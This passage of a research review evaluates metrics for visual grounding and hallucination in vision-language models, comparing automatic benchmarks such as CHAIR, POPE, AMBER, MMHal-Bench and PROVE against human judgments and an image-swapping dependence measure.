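A small error analysis in the same paper gives the most direct sign that training reduces some kinds of error more than others. Zou and colleagues drew 150 questions from two general tests and sorted the wrong answers of LLaVA and OPPO by type. From LLaVA to OPPO, errors about fine details fell from 12 to 3 and invented details from 11 to 7, but errors about size fell only from 18 to 17. A benchmark of questions about fine details would show a large gain from this training, and one about size almost none.

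The counts are small, and OPPO's add up to 40, although the paper gives a total of 39. The table's column heading also names OPPO, but its caption names AttWarp, which magnifies parts of the image before the model answers. It is therefore uncertain whether the gains come from preference training or from magnifying the image.

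## Which metrics track visual grounding best?

A score that tracks visual grounding should meet three conditions. It should match the judgments of people who check the model's text against the image. It should be lower for a model that guesses from patterns learned in training than for one that uses the image. And a model shouldn't be able to raise it by saying less.

None of the three is enough alone. People would find no error in "This is a photograph", so a test that matched their judgments perfectly could still reward uninformative answers. A model can also depend heavily on a picture and still misinterpret it.

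### Agreement with people who see the image

Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with MMHal-Bench's text-only judge in 21 of 96 cases (22%). With a sample this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. Sun and colleagues had found 94% agreement between the judge and people, but only on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and the score also covers how informative the answer is. The appendix reporting the 21 cases gives no matching count for MMHALBench-V, whose judge sees the image, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

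Amirloo and colleagues give no sample size for their finding that CHAIR and Object HalBench are noisy. Their evidence includes two descriptions, one of a cat in an orange suitcase and one of a parked truck, in which the benchmarks missed hallucinations. These examples show that the benchmarks can miss hallucinations, but not how often they do.

MHumanEval, the human evaluation that Yu and colleagues used for RLAIF-V, is larger. It has 146 prompts, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, and it covers many other models too. The same results table lists the automatic scores, so we can check which of them rank the models as the human readers do. We calculated the Spearman's rho values below, leaving out two entries that choose the best of many sampled answers. A positive value means that models the readers rate higher also tend to do better on the metric.

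| Automatic metric | All 18 models | The eight 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Object HalBench, responses with a wrong object | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| MMHal-Bench, rating | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| AMBER questions, F1 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| AMBER questions, accuracy | 0.42 | −0.20 |

Chance alone could produce a rho of up to about 0.47 with 18 models and 0.74 with eight. Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench also have an advantage because MHumanEval uses their prompts. Even so, AMBER's questions are a poor guide to what the readers found. POVID raised the AMBER F1 score from the base model's 77.7 to 87.4, but the readers found hallucinations in 67.8% of POVID's responses, one response more than the base model's 67.1%.

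Yu and colleagues report that RefoMB's automatic grading has 96% agreement with humans, but RefoMB's ranking of models hardly matches MHumanEval's. The two tests use different prompts, and accurate grading on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee the same ranking on another.

A good rank correlation can also hide large errors in the size of a gain. The next table combines the automatic hallucination rates from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, weighted 50 to 96 to match MHumanEval. All figures are percentages.

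| Model | Automatic rates combined | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.4 | 67.1 |
| POVID | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| HA-DPO | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 24.8 | 44.5 |

HA-DPO and POVID look identical on the automatic tests, but human readers found a gap of 21 responses between them. The automatic tests miss far more hallucinations from RLAIF-V than from its base model, so they show a gain of about 36 points where people found 23. The comparison is approximate because people read only 50 responses from Object HalBench.

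MHumanEval measures only whether a response contains a hallucination, which gives cautious models an advantage over detailed ones. The 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model hallucinated in 44.5% of its responses, slightly less often than GPT-4V at 45.9%. But it beat GPT-4V only 22.5% of the time in RefoMB's overall comparison, which also covers helpfulness.

### Dependence on the image

One way to test whether a model uses a picture is to replace it with another one. Lee did this with captions that LLaVA-1.5 had written, and measured how much training changed the log-probability of each object word, as described earlier. The result can be expressed as one number for each trained model:

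$$D = (d_{\text{real}} - d_{\text{invented}})_{\text{right image}} - (d_{\text{real}} - d_{\text{invented}})_{\text{wrong image}}$$

Here *d* is the average change in log-probability from the base model to the trained one. For RLAIF-V, *D* is 4.21 − 0.85 = 3.36. Since *e*^3.36 is about 29, the preference RLAIF-V gained in training for real objects over invented ones is about 29 times as strong with the right photograph as with a wrong one.

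A model can't raise *D* simply by becoming more cautious. If training halved the probability of every object, real or invented, both averages would fall by 0.69 and *D* would be zero.

The table lists *D* with two other scores. The first is the gain in CHAIRi over the base model at equal recall, on Lee's first COCO set. The second is the share of MHumanEval responses that contain a hallucination, which is 67.1% for the base model.

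| Model | Image dependence *D* (95% interval) | CHAIRi gain at equal recall | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.36 (2.71 to 3.98) | 4.3 | 44.5 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) | 2.4 | – |
| HA-DPO | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) | −1.5 | 53.4 |
| CSR | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) | 1.3 | – |
| POVID | −0.62 (−1.13 to −0.14) | 0.7 | 67.8 |

RLAIF-V ranks first on all three scores, while POVID shows little or no improvement on any of them, despite its large gain on AMBER's questions. On AMBER's captions, Lee measured a CHAIR of 9.8 for POVID, worse than the base model's 7.5, whereas Lu and colleagues list 5.2 for POVID and 7.8 for the base model. Lee asked for a detailed description, which may explain part of this difference.

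The scores for HA-DPO conflict. Human readers found far fewer hallucinations in its responses than in the base model's, but it showed no gain at equal recall and no added dependence on the image. This could be partly because the readers also marked wrong colours and positions, which Lee's measures don't count. HA-DPO may also have avoided errors by leaving more out of its responses, since its recall fell by 4.5 points.

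CHAIR-DPO shows why equal recall isn't proof of better grounding. It keeps a significant gain there, although its *D* is zero.

A *D* of zero means that training made a model no more dependent on the picture than LLaVA-1.5 already was, so the model may still use the picture. Lee also tested the base model on objects that its captions named but a trained model's captions didn't. When Lee ranked these objects by the base model's confidence, a real object ranked above an invented one about 68% of the time. With a swapped photograph, this fell to between 52% and 54%, close to guessing.

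Lu and colleagues used a different measure, which needs no labels for the objects. At each step of a description, a model gives every possible next word a probability. The measure compares these probabilities (*p*) with the ones the same model gives when it has the text but no image (*q*):

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance measures how much the image changes the model's probabilities for the next word. It is 0 when the image makes no difference and 1 when the probabilities with and without the image don't overlap. For example, if the next word must be "dog" or "cat", and the model gives "dog" 80% with the image and 30% without it, the distance is 0.37.

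Lu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 and the APASI model describe 1,000 COCO images and averaged the distance at each position in the text. APASI's distances were higher, which suggests that it relies less on the preceding words. However, its training targeted something very close to this measure. The model wrote the false sentences in its rejected responses without the image, so DPO taught it to move away from what it would write without the image.

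The distance also doesn't show whether the image led the model to the right word. A model that misreads a yellow cap as red because of the lighting would score well. Each model is measured on its own description, so differences between the descriptions could affect the result. Lu and colleagues compared only APASI and its base model, so it is unclear whether the measure would rank several trained models sensibly.

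### Checking free answers against a scene description

*Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, proposes PROVE, a test that scores what an answer leaves out separately from what it gets wrong. PROVE starts from 5,000 photographs with human-written captions averaging 136 words. A language model had already turned each caption into a scene graph, a list of about 41 small facts about objects, their attributes and their relations.

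GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers for each photograph, along with a short program that looks up each answer in the scene graph. Prabhu and colleagues discarded a question if its program failed (18.3% of cases) or returned a different answer (9.8%). Further filters for ambiguous, trivial or duplicate questions removed about half of the rest, leaving 10,600. Three people also judged each of 170 question-answer pairs about 100 other photographs, and by majority vote they found 98.2% of the answers correct.

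To score a model's response, a small language model splits it into facts of the same form. The two scores are:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{\text{facts in the correct answer that the response contains}}{\text{all facts in the correct answer}}$$

$$\text{truthfulness} = \frac{\text{facts in the response that the scene graph or image supports}}{\text{all facts in the response}}$$

Helpfulness leaves out facts that the question already gives away. For example, if the question is "How many puppies are in the image?" and the response is "There are four labradoodle puppies", the response states that there are puppies, that there are four, and that they are labradoodles. All three facts are in the scene graph, so truthfulness is 100%, and the response includes the number, so helpfulness is also 100%. A text-only judge with a brief caption could mark the breed as a hallucination. If the response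 had added a cat that wasn't there, truthfulness would fall to 75% and helpfulness would stay at 100%.

Prabhu and colleagues also had people rate responses from four models. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's *r*) between these ratings and several automatic scores.

| Scorer | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PROVE | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Prometheus-2 as judge | 0.57 | 0.32 |
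| LLaMA-3.1-8B as judge | 0.41 | 0.20 |

PROVE beats all three judges, but its truthfulness score, the one closest to grounding, correlates only moderately with human ratings. The score is 11% too high on average, mainly because the separate vision model that checks facts against the image accepts too many of them. Without that model, the score is 15% too low and the correlation falls to 0.39. The paper's main text doesn't say how many responses people rated, so the precision of these figures is unclear.

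Another weakness of PROVE is that it compares facts by the similarity of their wording, which doesn't separate wrong numbers from right ones very well. In published examples, the wrong answer "three" for a wall with five stripes got a helpfulness score of 74.8, while a correct answer about a sunny day got 70.8. These appear to be raw similarity scores, whereas the main results count a fact as matched only above a threshold of 0.75. But no threshold can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one when the wrong one scores higher.

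LLaVA-1.5-7B has the highest truthfulness of the 12 models tested, at 87.3%, narrowly ahead of its 13-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o has 85.7% but leads on helpfulness, with 57.9% against 50.5%. Prabhu and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.5's result to its restraint, so a model can score well on truthfulness alone by saying less. The correlation between truthfulness and helpfulness across models is 0.1, which is closer to no relationship than to the trade-off they describe. None of the 12 entries is a method for reducing hallucinations, so how RLAIF-V or POVID would score is unknown.

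### Four rival recommendations

Yan and colleagues recommend a judge that counts false claims, and scores from their HQH benchmark matched human judgments better than MMHal-Bench's did. Yu and colleagues' work on training data also supports this approach. People agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs from their claim-checking labeller, compared with 92.3% of those in VLFeedback, where GPT-4V graded whole answers. Even a smaller labeller, with 12 billion parameters, reached 90.0% by checking claims. The drawback is that such a judge gives no credit for useful detail.

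Amirloo and colleagues report both recall and the rating of a judge that sees the image, so that recall can reveal a model that merely says less. But the two scores can move in opposite directions. In five versions of their BDHS method that used noisy images, recall rose from the base model's 68.1% to between 74.5% and 76.1%, while the judge's rating fell from 2.75 to between 2.38 and 2.49. On POVID's data, however, DPO and two alternative training formulas raised both scores. Reporting both makes such a conflict visible but doesn't settle which model is better.

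**Comparing CHAIR at equal recall** ranks RLAIF-V as the best of the trained models, and the image-swapping test supports that ranking. But the method requires the base model as well as the trained one, covers only objects, and its scores can improve even when training adds no dependence on the image, as with CHAIR-DPO.

**POPE with the yes ratio.** Lee also recommends reporting how often a model answers "yes", because changes in this ratio accounted for nearly all of the trained models' changes on POPE. But reporting this ratio doesn't correct POPE's wrong labels or its sensitivity to negated questions, and a good POPE score is weak evidence of how well a model's free text is grounded.

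### How the metrics do on four tests

The table compares metrics on whether they agree with people and avoid rewarding models for saying less. It also includes two practical requirements: a metric should give similar results when the prompt changes, and it should cover more than objects. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far ran the check. A dash means only that no figure for it appears above.

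| Metric | Agreement with people | Stability under rewording | Resistance to saying less | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, Object HalBench, AMBER captions | 0.80 for Object HalBench on MHumanEval | Weak (0.53 for AMBER) | No | Objects |
| CHAIR at equal recall | Untested | Untested | Yes | Objects |
| POPE with the yes ratio | Closer than free-answer tests, for POPE itself | Weak (0.36) | Yes | Objects |
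| AMBER questions | 0.50 on MHumanEval | Weak (0.36) | No | Objects, attributes, contact |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.75 in Yan and colleagues' check | –, but 0.88 on a rerun | Partial | Any |
| MMHALBench-V | Better than MMHal-Bench, no count | Untested | Partial | Any |
| HQH | Better than MMHal-Bench | – | No | Eight types |
| PROVE | 0.81 helpfulness, 0.57 truthfulness | Untested | Yes, with both scores | Objects, attributes, relations |
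| Image dependence *D* | Untested | Untested | Yes | Objects |
| Distance with and without the image | Untested | Untested | Untested | Any, but not whether the word is right |

The correlations with human judgments come from studies that used different models and prompts, so a difference between 0.75 and 0.80 doesn't show which metric is better. MMHal-Bench only partly prevents models from scoring well by saying less. Its rating rewards informative answers, but a vague answer without errors still gets at least 3 points out of 6.

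No metric passes all four tests. Most metrics that are hard to raise by saying less cover only objects, and most that cover more kinds of error can reward a shorter answer. PROVE comes closest to covering more kinds of error without rewarding shorter answers, but its truthfulness score is only moderately accurate, and its results under reworded questions are unknown. The evidence for Lee's two measures, CHAIR at equal recall and *D*, comes entirely from LLaVA-1.5-7B and models trained from it.
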